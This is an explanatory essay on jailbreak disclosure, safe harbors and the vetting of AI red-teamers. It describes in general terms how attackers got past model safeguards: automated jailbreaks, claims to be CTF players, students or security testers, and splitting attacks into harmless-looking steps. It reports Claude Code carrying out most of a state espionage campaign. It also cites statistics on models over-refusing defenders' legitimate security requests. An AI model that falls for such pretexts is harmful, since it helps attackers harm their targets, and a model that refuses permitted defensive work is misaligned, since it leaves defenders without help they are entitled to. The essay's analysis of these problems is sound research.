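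Some methods last longer. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that refines an attack using only a system's responses. CNAS reports that a month earlier, Anthropic's defenses had undergone more than 1,700 hours of testing without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. When Zhu and colleagues ran the new technique against Anthropic's classifiers, between 92% and 100% of their harmful test requests got through, depending on the model. A single run produced 135 different attack texts, so blocking any one of them would achieve little. However, the technique doesn't help someone who only wants to paste in a prompt, and Zhu and colleagues describe it as an option for a well-resourced attacker.

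This complicates the ranking of the four kinds of release. A prompt is easy to use but may soon stop working, while a general method takes more skill and can remain useful for much longer. The prompt is more dangerous in the first few days after publication, but the method could be more dangerous over a year, particularly if software can supply the skill it requires.

### How useful a jailbroken answer is

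Even when a jailbreak gets an answer, the answer may be poor. Some jailbreaks bury the question in extra text or disguise it so heavily that the model misinterprets it. If the resulting instructions are wrong, the misuser has gained little.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure the loss. Few people can judge whether a set of bomb instructions would work, so the team made harmless questions forbidden instead. They instructed or trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions about biology or mathematics. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they reworded school arithmetic to include dangerous-sounding terms, so that the model had to add up bombs. They then tried to get past the refusals with eight types of attack, and compared the answers with the correct ones. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses:

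*jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ normal accuracy*

The calculation leaves out questions the model still refused. If a model normally gets 90% of questions right but only 45% when jailbroken, the tax is 50%.

The tax depended heavily on the attack. One method, in which a second AI model keeps rewording the request, reduced accuracy in mathematics by as much as 92%. Another, which shows the model many examples of compliance, reduced it very little. So in early 2025 a misuser who picked a jailbreak at random might well have received a useless answer, but would have avoided this by choosing carefully.

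A year later Zhu and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and, for the most part, better jailbreaks. They tested five Claude models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly in biology, that stood in for questions about biological weapons. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. The strongest, Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting, lost an average of 7.7%, and just 2% with Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 did better on all five sets than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

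The loss in performance was greater on harder tasks. Across all the models, it averaged 12.0% on the questions that relied most on recall and 21.8% on those that required the most reasoning. In a preliminary experiment with a version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%. A misuser looking for facts therefore loses little, but one who wants the model to do a long piece of work may still lose a good deal.

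Both teams used harmless questions and assumed that dangerous ones would give the same results, and Zhu and colleagues studied only one company's models. Still, the trend weakens the hope that poor answers will keep jailbreaks harmless. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this, and since they work for a developer, they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

A good answer may still give a misuser nothing new, as seems to have been the case with the Amazon finding. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially a request to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the one attack demonstration that Fable 5 had written.

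Anthropic was not alarmed by Amazon's findings, but it wanted its product back on sale. Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who heads the firm Luta Security, saw the findings and was not alarmed either. She said the prompts supported defensive work and did not involve mass exploitation, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Kahn's *'Fix this code'* (2026) reports that she found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk that attackers would use it.

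The episode also shows why critics want testers to wait before publishing. Anthropic, Amazon and the government spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence. A tester who posts a jailbreak on the day they discover it can't yet know how much it helps misusers, and can't take it back if it proves to help them a lot.

### Testers as a disguise

The argument also holds that misusers could imitate the testers themselves. A safe harbor would create a publicly described role for people who make forbidden requests for good reasons, and a misuser could learn to play it. Bostrom calls the risk of giving people something to copy, such as a bad role model, a "template hazard."

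Misusers can already invent a respectable purpose, and some hackers have posed as security testers to get a model's help. One of the more successful jailbreaks in Zhu and colleagues' collection falsely claimed that the request served an official purpose. Misusers don't need a safe harbor to make such claims, because security testing was a recognized profession long before chatbots existed. A safe harbor therefore adds little danger if it only protects testers from lawsuits, more if it keeps their accounts open, and the most if it gives them a version of the model with fewer safeguards.

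### What secrecy costs

Keeping jailbreaks secret can also harm defenders, especially when a jailbreak works on other providers' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the non-disclosure agreement for Anthropic's bug bounty covers even jailbreaks the company has fixed, unless Anthropic consents to disclosure, and that OpenAI's covers all findings. It is unclear whether participants may warn a second company with the same weakness.

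Many testers have nobody to report flaws to. Piao, Li and Woods examined 264 companies in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Even when a channel exists, it may not help. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

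Bostrom adds that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable. British officials support more reporting. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute said that bug bounties for safeguard failures could reduce the risk, much as disclosure has made ordinary software safer.

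Voters and lawmakers also need some information to hold providers to account, but they don't need the prompts. A tester could announce that a model had failed, and when the provider fixed it, without helping anyone repeat the attack. But a non-disclosure agreement that covers every finding forbids that announcement too.

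## The view that testers must be vetted and findings held back

A third group thinks providers can allow outside testing without helping misusers, as long as someone vets the testers before they start and controls what they publish. Longpre and colleagues would instead let anyone test and judge the testers' conduct afterwards, while critics of open publication doubt that a tester's good conduct makes a jailbreak any safer.

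Vetting testers keeps privileges, such as access to a model that refuses less, away from people who would misuse them, while limits on publication keep the findings away from misusers who never applied to be testers. A program can have one without the other. For example, a contest may admit almost anyone but keep the winning attacks secret, and a vetted researcher may be free to publish everything.

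OpenAI and Anthropic both run programs along these lines. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for its security program, that knowing who applicants are and what they do lets it offer riskier capabilities to more defenders. OpenAI doesn't expect this to "prevent all potential misuse".

### How vetted access works

The simplest arrangement is a researcher access program, in which a company picks outside researchers and authorizes their work. Three other kinds of access have more detailed rules:

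| | Private bounty | Open prize contest | Verified access for security work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Anyone, but the company chooses | Most adults | Individuals for the lowest tier, organizations for all |
| What the organizer asks for | Name, affiliation, experience | Age and country | Identity or business documents, and proof of security work for higher tiers |
| Safeguards on the model | The usual ones | The usual ones | Fewer refusals, for hacking tasks only |
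| What the organizer keeps | Everything the tester submits | The attacks, for use in later tests | Records of use, with some exceptions |
| What the tester may publish | Almost nothing without consent | Depends on the contest | Flaws in other software, through coordinated disclosure |

Verified access has the most elaborate checks because it lets members do the most. The October 6, 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. A freelance researcher can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access. The applicant describes the work, shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Members can then use Claude for jobs such as analyzing malware or confirming that a suspected flaw is real.

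Only organizations can apply for Red Team Access, which covers writing working attacks. A small testing firm without a major accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, and two testers with recognized certificates. It also needs a redacted report, contract, or client reference from the past year, and must attest that it runs background checks. The highest tier is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank payment networks. Anthropic reviews those applicants together with the US government and allows each organization 25 users by default.

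Anthropic forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. It also stores members' data to monitor for misuse, though some organizations are exempt.

OpenAI has two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and individuals can normally apply only for Blue. Applicants need a paid plan and a physical security key. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, they also go through a government ID check and know-your-customer screening similar to a bank's. Blue members get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol when they switch Daybreak on, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organization has Red. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized hacking model, requires additional approval.

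Organizations also take on a financial risk. Under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, if someone uses a customer's credentials in breach of the terms, the customer must cover what OpenAI then owes to third parties. The usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply, so customers have a good reason to guard their logins.

These programs let members use a model to test other systems, but not red-team the model itself. Under Red Team Access, a firm may use Claude to attack a client's network with the client's consent, but it may not attack Claude. Anthropic changes only its cybersecurity safeguards for members, and its usage policy, including the ban on unauthorized jailbreaking, still applies in full. OpenAI lets members use Daybreak only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they don't own OpenAI's models. A verified member therefore has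 no more permission than any other customer to test whether a model will write hate speech.

### Bounties for breaking the safeguards

Both companies run private bounties for attacks on the safeguards themselves. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of dangerous biology questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised its top reward for a similar jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 and made the program permanent. The April version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, required a single prompt that got answers to all five of its questions in a fresh chat without triggering the company's moderation.

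Anthropic gives accepted testers free access to a separately named model with the same classifiers as its most advanced public model. Testers may use it only for authorized red teaming. This largely solves the problem of distinguishing a tester from a malicious user who sends the same request, because Anthropic knows that any request to that model should be a test.

Admitting the wrong person to a bounty also does less damage than admitting them to Red Team Access. In a bounty, they would get free access to a model and a list of questions, but they would still have to get past the safeguards. Red Team Access would give them a model that refuses less from the first day.

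Testers must sign non-disclosure agreements that cover more than the jailbreaks themselves. Anthropic's participants may say that the program exists and that they take part in it, but they may not discuss the questions, the classifiers or the other participants without permission. Anthropic may store, share and publish their submissions indefinitely. OpenAI's agreement also covers testers' communications. These bounties cover only a small part of what independent testers look for, so someone who finds a model encouraging self-harm would have to report it elsewhere.

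### Gray Swan's contest

Gray Swan is a Pittsburgh startup that helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models. On its online Arena, people compete for money by getting AI models to break their rules. On October 20 it opened its largest contest yet, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, as Kahn reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026). The subject was indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something, such as a web page, that an AI agent will read while working for someone else.

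The Arena has few entry requirements. Terms that Gray Swan posted in 2025 require participants to be at least 18 and bar people in Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria and Cuba. In the October contest, the models had their safeguards on and worked in simulated environments, where a hijacked agent could do no real damage. Gray Swan monitored the agents for signs of escape and required a human to direct each one. It banned people from this contest and later ones if they ignored a misbehaving agent.

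Gray Swan also runs private arenas, sometimes with models that have no safeguards. It vets the participants in these arenas and has them sign non-disclosure agreements. It may invite the best public contestants into its red-teaming community, where they can work on real testing jobs. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, who might not have had a penetration-testing certificate. Open contests can find people whom a credential check would miss. But doing well in a contest doesn't show that someone is honest, so Gray Swan still needs another check before it gives anyone a model without safeguards.

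Gray Swan also uses the competitions' attacks in its own tests, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It publishes the results for each model but keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. The organizers of an earlier prompt-injection contest instead released its attacks as a public dataset, *LLMail-Inject* (2025), which both researchers and fraudsters can study without asking permission.

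### A leak through an evaluator

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a limited test release of Claude Mythos Preview. A small group from a private online forum gained access to the model the same day. Bloomberg first reported the story, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group used the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's outside evaluators. According to Fortune (2026), hackers had taken information about Anthropic's past practices from Mercor, an AI training startup, and the group used it to guess where to find the model.

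The group reportedly kept using the model, though not for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems.

A better identity check would probably not have stopped this, because the credentials used belonged to someone with a legitimate job testing the model. Vetting testers therefore has to include controlling their accounts. Anthropic now requires members of its security program to replace their API keys, the passwords that software uses, at least every seven days, and from December 15 it will bar long-lived keys even in the lowest tier. OpenAI forbids members to share credentials. Such rules limit what a thief can do with a stolen key, but they can't stop a member from submitting a request for a friend.

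There seems to be no public report of anyone using verified access at OpenAI or Anthropic to carry out an attack. That is only mildly reassuring, since Anthropic's current tiers are two months old and a company that discovered such a case might not announce it. OpenAI removed Blue access from some individuals after finding a fault in its verification process, but it apologized, invited them to reapply, and did not mention any misuse.

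### Who gets chosen

Longpre and colleagues' 2024 objection concerned independence more than security. If a company decides who may test its models, it can favor researchers who share its outlook. The group reported a "strong impression" that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants to its access programs, while people without connections might get no answer. This impression came from the same informal conversations as the group's evidence on deterrence, so it is better evidence of distrust than of favoritism. The group itself suggested that the problem arose partly because companies had too few people reading the applications.

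Published criteria remove some of this discretion. A security firm can now look up which certificates Anthropic accepts, and it can reapply seven days after being turned down. But the companies still make the final decision. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. OpenAI won't explain why an identity check failed, and its support staff can't overrule the result. It also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem" when deciding what access to give, a criterion that could justify almost any choice.

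Vetting is hardest on people who don't belong to an institution. However skilled they are, they can't apply for Red Team Access or, through the normal process, for Daybreak Red. OpenAI also doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, so an honest and skilled tester may be unable to apply because of where they live.

Defenders of vetting can reply that nobody has a right to a hacking model with fewer safeguards, and that a rejected applicant still has the ordinary product. This is a good reply for the security programs but a weaker one for bounties, because providers that ban unauthorized jailbreaking leave a rejected applicant with no permitted way to test the safeguards. The reply would be much stronger if vetting governed only the extra privileges and a technical safe harbor protected people who test the ordinary product, an arrangement that is compatible with the case for vetting.

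If universities and nonprofits chose the testers, as Longpre and colleagues proposed, a company would find it harder to keep out its critics. But amateurs like the Melbourne lawyer would still have Southen's problem of finding an institution to vouch for them, and an institution that must answer for any misuse may prefer people it already employs.

### Deciding what to release

Someone has to decide who may see a tester's findings. Maple and colleagues give a detailed example in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark of October 2026, explaining what they withheld and how they decided.

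Because nobody can take back a published result, they judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically lead to, even if the typical harm would be slight. They recommend weighing how severe a weakness is, whether it transfers to other models, whether attackers could exploit it on a large scale and whether anyone can patch it. The last factor calls for particular caution here, because all eight models in the benchmark are open-weight.

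For each of the 11 kinds of harm, the team also asked whether anyone can undo the damage, whether the content has a lawful use, how capable the people likely to act on it are, and whether what those people lack is information or materials.

For weapons of mass destruction, the answers favored withholding each model's results in later releases too, because the worst outcomes are catastrophic and attackers are held back partly by a lack of specialized knowledge. For child sexual exploitation, child-safety experts advised that organizations responding to abuse would benefit from knowing how each model performs, even though the content has no lawful purpose. MLCommons plans to publish those figures once it can attach margins of error, a condition that one of its member organizations proposed.

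Besides the overall grades, MLCommons published its scoring rules, the error rates of its automated judge, and averages across the models for each kind of harm and each broad type of attack. It shows the judge's inner workings only to authorized reviewers, because a developer who knew them could tune a model to get good scores from it.

MLCommons took all of these attacks from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so its secrecy can't keep the techniques from a determined attacker. It does hide which attacks it selected, the finished prompts and which attack works on which model. Hiding these probably protects the test more than it hinders attackers.

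Anthropic would give more weight to what attackers can already do. As the Log4Shell example showed, its draft severity scale rates a jailbreak at zero if it takes attackers no further than their existing tools, even if it works for many tasks and is easy to turn into an attack. The scale is meant to help companies and governments discuss risk and doesn't settle what a tester should publish, but it suggests that a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new needs little secrecy.

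Gray Swan publishes the kind of figures that MLCommons holds back. In November it reported that attacks seeking help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of success per attempt against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Misusers learn from these figures which model to try first, and customers which one to avoid. Publication is easier to defend for these models than it would be for an open-weight model, because both are hosted and their providers can fix them. But even organizations that believe in withholding some findings have not yet agreed on which ones to withhold.

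### One researcher's rules

MLCommons could consult working groups and outside experts before it published, but most independent testers decide alone what to publish. Harry Owiredu-Ashley, a researcher with no institutional funding, built a system in which one AI model tries to talk another out of its refusals over as many as ten rounds. In *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), the system attacked Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 with five forbidden tasks each. It succeeded in 4 of the 15 conversations, three times with its first message.

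Owiredu-Ashley published the general approaches that worked, such as presenting a request as academic research, but withheld the prompts and the descriptions of two tasks. Researchers who want to repeat the work can ask for the full material, and "verified AI safety researchers" can get summaries of the missing tasks. The paper gives no procedure for verifying anyone. A single author answering emails has to make the same judgment, with much less information, as Anthropic, which asks for passports and business records.

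Owiredu-Ashley told none of the three providers before publishing, on the grounds that the approaches were already well known and exposed no new technical flaw. That argument is reasonable for the approaches, but the exact prompts are different, because sending them to the providers privately would not have helped anyone misuse the models.

The paper's other choice, to release the framework, is harder to reconcile with its caution. Owiredu-Ashley withheld a handful of prompts, but the release included the attacking model, a version of Meta's Llama retrained so that it wouldn't refuse to write attacks. By the ordering in the previous section, publishing an automated tool is more dangerous than publishing prompts. This one may not be very dangerous in practice. Running it as the paper describes takes four expensive graphics processors, and in early trials with longer conversations the attacking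 model drifted off task and started thanking its target for "your thoughtful insights". But a misuser with a better attacking model could still use the rest of the framework.

### Who can check the rest

Withheld prompts make results harder to verify. The ADVERSA results come from one conversation per task and model, which Owiredu-Ashley says is too few to generalize from. Owiredu-Ashley had planned to run 6,000 conversations, but the cost was too high. A better-funded researcher could run the larger study, but would need Owiredu-Ashley's cooperation to repeat the original 15 conversations.

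Maple and colleagues have a stronger answer to this objection. Their authorized reviewers can see the complete record of every test, and they recommend timestamping submissions so that a tester could later prove who found something first. So far, however, they report only one review of the attacks, and it was done by a member of the consortium. Controlled access answers the objection only if people with no stake in the benchmark are given access.

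A more serious problem with the private bounties is that the company that pays for a finding also decides whether to make it public. Some findings are published, as in the study by Zhu and colleagues, but Anthropic chose to publish that paper. A tester can't choose to publish a finding that the company wants to withhold.

Public bodies could take over some of these decisions. NIST, the US standards agency, describes how its Center for AI Standards and Innovation worked with the UK AI Security Institute, Gray Swan and several AI companies on a paper based on an earlier contest. In that contest, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and "no model came out clean", as Dziemian reported in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (2026). The paper (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has authors from both government bodies and from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.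 The companies' involvement didn't keep an unflattering result from being published, though a reader might trust a comparison of models more if their makers hadn't helped to write it.

A public body could do the same for private bounties. If testers could send it their findings, it could confirm that a jailbreak had worked and that the fix holds, without releasing the prompt. Most researchers still couldn't repeat the test, but someone outside the company could. The body would need the legal right to publish over the company's objection. A collection of every provider's worst jailbreaks would also be a target for theft, so the body would need to guard it better than the contractor guarded its access to Mythos.

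## Whether a provider can tell a tester from a misuser at the time

A provider that runs a private bounty can give testers a separate model and treat every request to it as a test. On the ordinary product, it has to judge each account as the requests come in. It can use the text of a request, the account's past activity, and any facts it has verified about the person.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses asking users what they want a powerful model for, vetting their identity, and watching their accounts for sudden changes in activity.

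Most of the public evidence is about people who use a model to test or attack other computers, or who pretend to be testing them. Providers have published much less about accounts that tested the model itself, though the problem is similar.

### What the text of a request shows

A provider can learn from the text of a prompt roughly what the sender wants and how much harm an answer could do. Sometimes that is enough to decide whether to answer. No user of a public chatbot needs a recipe for nerve gas, so the provider can refuse without knowing who is asking. A tester who gets that refusal learns that the safeguard works.

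The sender's purpose matters when an answer has both honest and criminal uses. Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that AI safety systems lack the real-world context of such requests, so they sometimes arbitrarily refuse honest people or help dishonest ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a "meaningful share" of threat activity in a "gray zone" that includes ordinary tasks such as translating a text or creating a website.

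*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse people known to be honest. It used requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The data covered 2,390 exchanges with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all models from 2024. The models refused or gave evasive answers 12.2% of the time. Claude did so most often (19.5%) and Llama least (6.6%).

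The models most often refused to help with some of the work that defenders most need. They refused 43.8% of requests about making a system harder to break into and 34.3% of requests about analyzing malware, but never refused to help with reading logs. They refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts.

Those words alone don't explain the refusals. Campbell and colleagues trained one program to predict refusals from attack vocabulary and claims of authorization, and another to predict them from a numerical representation of each prompt's overall meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the first scored 0.57 and the second 0.83. The models seem to have refused requests that were close in meaning to an attack, as a defender's questions often are.

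When students mentioned that they were defenders or were taking part in a sanctioned competition, the refusal rate was 21.8%, compared with 11.6% when they didn't. This may be because they offered explanations mainly when they wanted something sensitive. To check this, the team rewrote refused prompts without the explanation, and the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be chance, since a model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Prompts that combined an explanation with attack vocabulary had a refusal rate of 50%, but the paper's other percentages imply that this figure is based on only about ten exchanges.

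Newer models may have the opposite weakness. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorization more readily than Opus 5 did. Neither tendency is clearly better, because a model that can't check a claim will fail honest people if it distrusts them and help liars if it believes them.

Benchmarks are of little help here. On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests while still answering similar harmless ones. The index starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and deliberately leaves out areas that depend heavily on context, such as data privacy. That is a sensible place to start, but a model could score well and still have no way to tell a tester from a criminal who sends the same words.

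### Spies who posed as competitors, students and testers

Misusers tell the same stories the students did. In November 2025 Google and Anthropic each described state-linked hackers who posed as people with honest reasons for asking.

According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), a hacker or group linked to China asked Google's Gemini to find weaknesses in an already compromised system. When Gemini declined, they claimed to be playing capture-the-flag, a hacking practice contest, and Gemini gave them useful information. They apparently learned from this, because they began many later requests with the same claim, including some that supported phishing and break-ins.

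Google says these questions would normally be benign if a real competitor asked them. A filter strict enough to stop the hackers would therefore also have stopped the competitors they were imitating. Google closed the hackers' accounts and strengthened its classifiers and the model against such attacks. It doesn't report how these changes affected real competitors.

When Gemini refused to help an Iranian group known as MuddyWater with research for custom malware, the group claimed to be working on a final university project or writing a paper. It later asked for help with a script that contained the address of its own control server and an encryption key. Google used this mistake to disrupt the wider campaign. Google says less about how it caught the hackers linked to China, noting only that Gemini had refused some of their requests.

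Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a larger operation. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

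The group's operators had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were using it for defensive testing. They divided the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, each of which looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The deception worked long enough for the attacks to begin. Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity and spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it identified them.

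MuddyWater was exposed because it revealed its own server, and the espionage group because it was too active for too long. So in the cases the companies explain, the group was not exposed by an implausible story. But these are only the cases the companies noticed. A group that made no such mistake and asked only occasional questions might never appear in a report.

### What an account's behavior adds

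A provider can spot some signs of misuse only by looking at many requests together. Small jobs that look harmless on their own may add up to a break-in, and a sudden jump in use may mean that someone has stolen the account.

The espionage group sent thousands of requests at its peak, sometimes several per second. That rate shows the group was using software, but testers such as Owiredu-Ashley use software too. The group also relied mainly on open-source tools for penetration testing, the authorized break-ins that security firms sell.

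Rewording a request after a refusal is just as ambiguous. The hackers linked to China did it, and so does anyone testing whether a model will keep refusing. OpenAI lists repeated violations after warnings among its reasons for closing accounts, and a thorough tester could easily fit that description.

The best evidence of misuse may be a real victim. Someone testing whether Claude will help with a break-in can learn just as much by directing it at a practice machine. The espionage group had Claude log in to a company's systems with stolen passwords, copy data and sort it by its value to intelligence services, none of which is needed to test Claude's safeguards. Providers can see more of this kind of evidence when a model works as an agent, because the model handles the stolen data itself instead of only giving advice.

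This clue has limits too, because a provider can't always tell a practice machine from a real one. That is why the contest story was useful to the hackers linked to China. Penetration testers also break into real systems, under contracts the provider normally doesn't see. If a provider waits for stolen data to appear, the break-in has already happened. The provider may never see fraud committed outside the chatbot.

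Misusers can also make their activity harder for a provider to interpret. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes weapons developers who divided their work among many sessions so that no single session revealed the work's full purpose. It also describes an account through which a reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Such an account combines the activity of several people, so its overall pattern may be a poor guide to what any of them intends.

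### Security workers who report wrongful bans

Mistakes that harm honest users are hard to document because often only the user describes them publicly. In *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a development team writes that OpenAI closed the team's account on June 21, 2026, for "Cyber Abuse" in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The team says it was testing its own app and servers and that OpenAI rejected its appeal.

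A recruiter in *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive* blames a ban on pasting in résumés of candidates for red-team jobs, which would naturally mention hacking. In *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, users discuss accounts that OpenAI restored on appeal, but one user reports that a bot rejected an appeal within ten minutes.

All these accounts rest on the users' word. OpenAI could see activity that forum readers can't, and a criminal who had lost an account might post the same complaint. None of the three posts clearly comes from someone who was testing OpenAI's models. At most, the posts show how the company treats people whose work resembles hacking.

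OpenAI admitted in June 2026 that a bug had caused some wrongful suspensions, according to *OpenAI Admits Bug Behind Incorrect Account Suspensions and Begins Restoring Affected Users*. That would confirm that honest users lose accounts by mistake, but nothing links the bug to security work.

A blocked request is a smaller setback than a ban, but it can still disrupt a defender's work. *The safety penalty*, from Cisco's security research arm, Talos, uses its title phrase to mean the friction caused when a model's safeguards get in the way of legitimate security tasks. Talos recommends that organizations track how often models refuse their requests and plan accordingly.

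Providers have better data on wrongful bans, and Anthropic publishes some of it. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the following six months.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |

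Bans rose about eightfold, while successful appeals rose almost 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or it may have become more willing to correct them. The 42,000 successful appeals suggest that tens of thousands of honest users lost their accounts for a time, though Anthropic may have restored some accounts for other reasons.

There were only about 3.5% as many appeals as bans, so many more mistaken bans may have gone unappealed. But if most of the banned accounts belonged to people who could open another, the lack of appeals is weak evidence about whether they were innocent. The figures also cover every reason for a ban, including use from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. They don't show how many of the restored accounts belonged to security workers, let alone to people testing Claude.

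OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts child-safety reports and government requests for data for the same six months, but neither count measures wrongful bans. If providers reported appeals separately for each type of violation, outsiders could at least see whether hacking-related bans are wrong more often than others.

### When the credentials are real

Facts about a person that a provider can verify are harder to invent than a story in a prompt, and vetted access programs check them before granting access. But a passport shows only who someone is, and a check at sign-up doesn't show who is using the account a month later.

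Criminals exploit that gap. Anthropic describes a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys and mixed the traffic with that of the keys' legitimate owners. Another group set up lookalike websites that relayed a real identity check, then captured the verified session when a victim completed it.

A real background in security doesn't guarantee honesty either. One extortionist claimed to have earned bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had robbed. Two members of a group that targeted about fifty organizations were computer students at a Chinese university, and one had interned at a security company, so the story that MuddyWater invented would have been true of both students.

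Biology is a harder case, because even a close look at the researchers and their work did not establish the purpose of the research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which people used Claude for biological research that could also support weapons development. It banned accounts in these cases, but described the people involved as working scientists and did not claim that they intended harm.

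In one case, Anthropic's classifier blocked requests related to a grant application for research that would alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. The changes could make the virus more dangerous, but similar work can help researchers develop vaccines. The company investigated further partly because the research was to take place at a military institute. In the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised."

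Outside experts who had seen the report before its release made stronger claims than Anthropic did. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models.

The scientists had disguised where they were, and Anthropic formally banned several of them for using Claude from countries where it isn't available. Hiding one's location looks suspicious, but an honest scientist there would also have had to do it to use Claude. One researcher also had Claude keep the descriptions of a toxin and a viral protein vague in progress reports. That is more troubling, though it doesn't prove the work was for a weapon.

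Even a truthful answer about the purpose might have misled the company. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons program with thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. A scientist in such a program could pass an identity check, describe the research as they understood it, and still be helping to build a weapon.

Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in highly technical fields with both peaceful and military uses. It sees trusted user programs as the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. Such a program could gather much more information than a filter can, but checking degrees and employers would not be enough, since the people in this case were real scientists. Somebody would have to judge the research and the institution behind it.

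Excluding whole institutions would be simpler but would shut out many honest people. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, and most were ordinary civilian science.

None of these scientists was testing a model, but a provider that relies on a tester's credentials faces the same limit. It can tell from a university post that someone has a plausible reason to study jailbreaks, but not what they will do with the answers.

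### How many flagged accounts belong to misusers

Even a fairly accurate detector can wrongly flag many people if misusers are rare among the accounts it examines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 accounts send requests that look like jailbreaks, and that 500 of them belong to misusers. The other 9,500 belong to testers, students, novelists and people who are just curious. The detector catches 90% of the misusers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else:

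*misusers flagged = 0.90 × 500 = 450*

*others flagged = 0.05 × 9,500 = 475*

Of the 925 flagged accounts, about 49% belong to misusers. If misusers learn to imitate testers and the detector catches only 60% of them, it flags 300 misusers and the same 475 others, so only 39% of its flags are correct. It also misses 200 misusers instead of 50.

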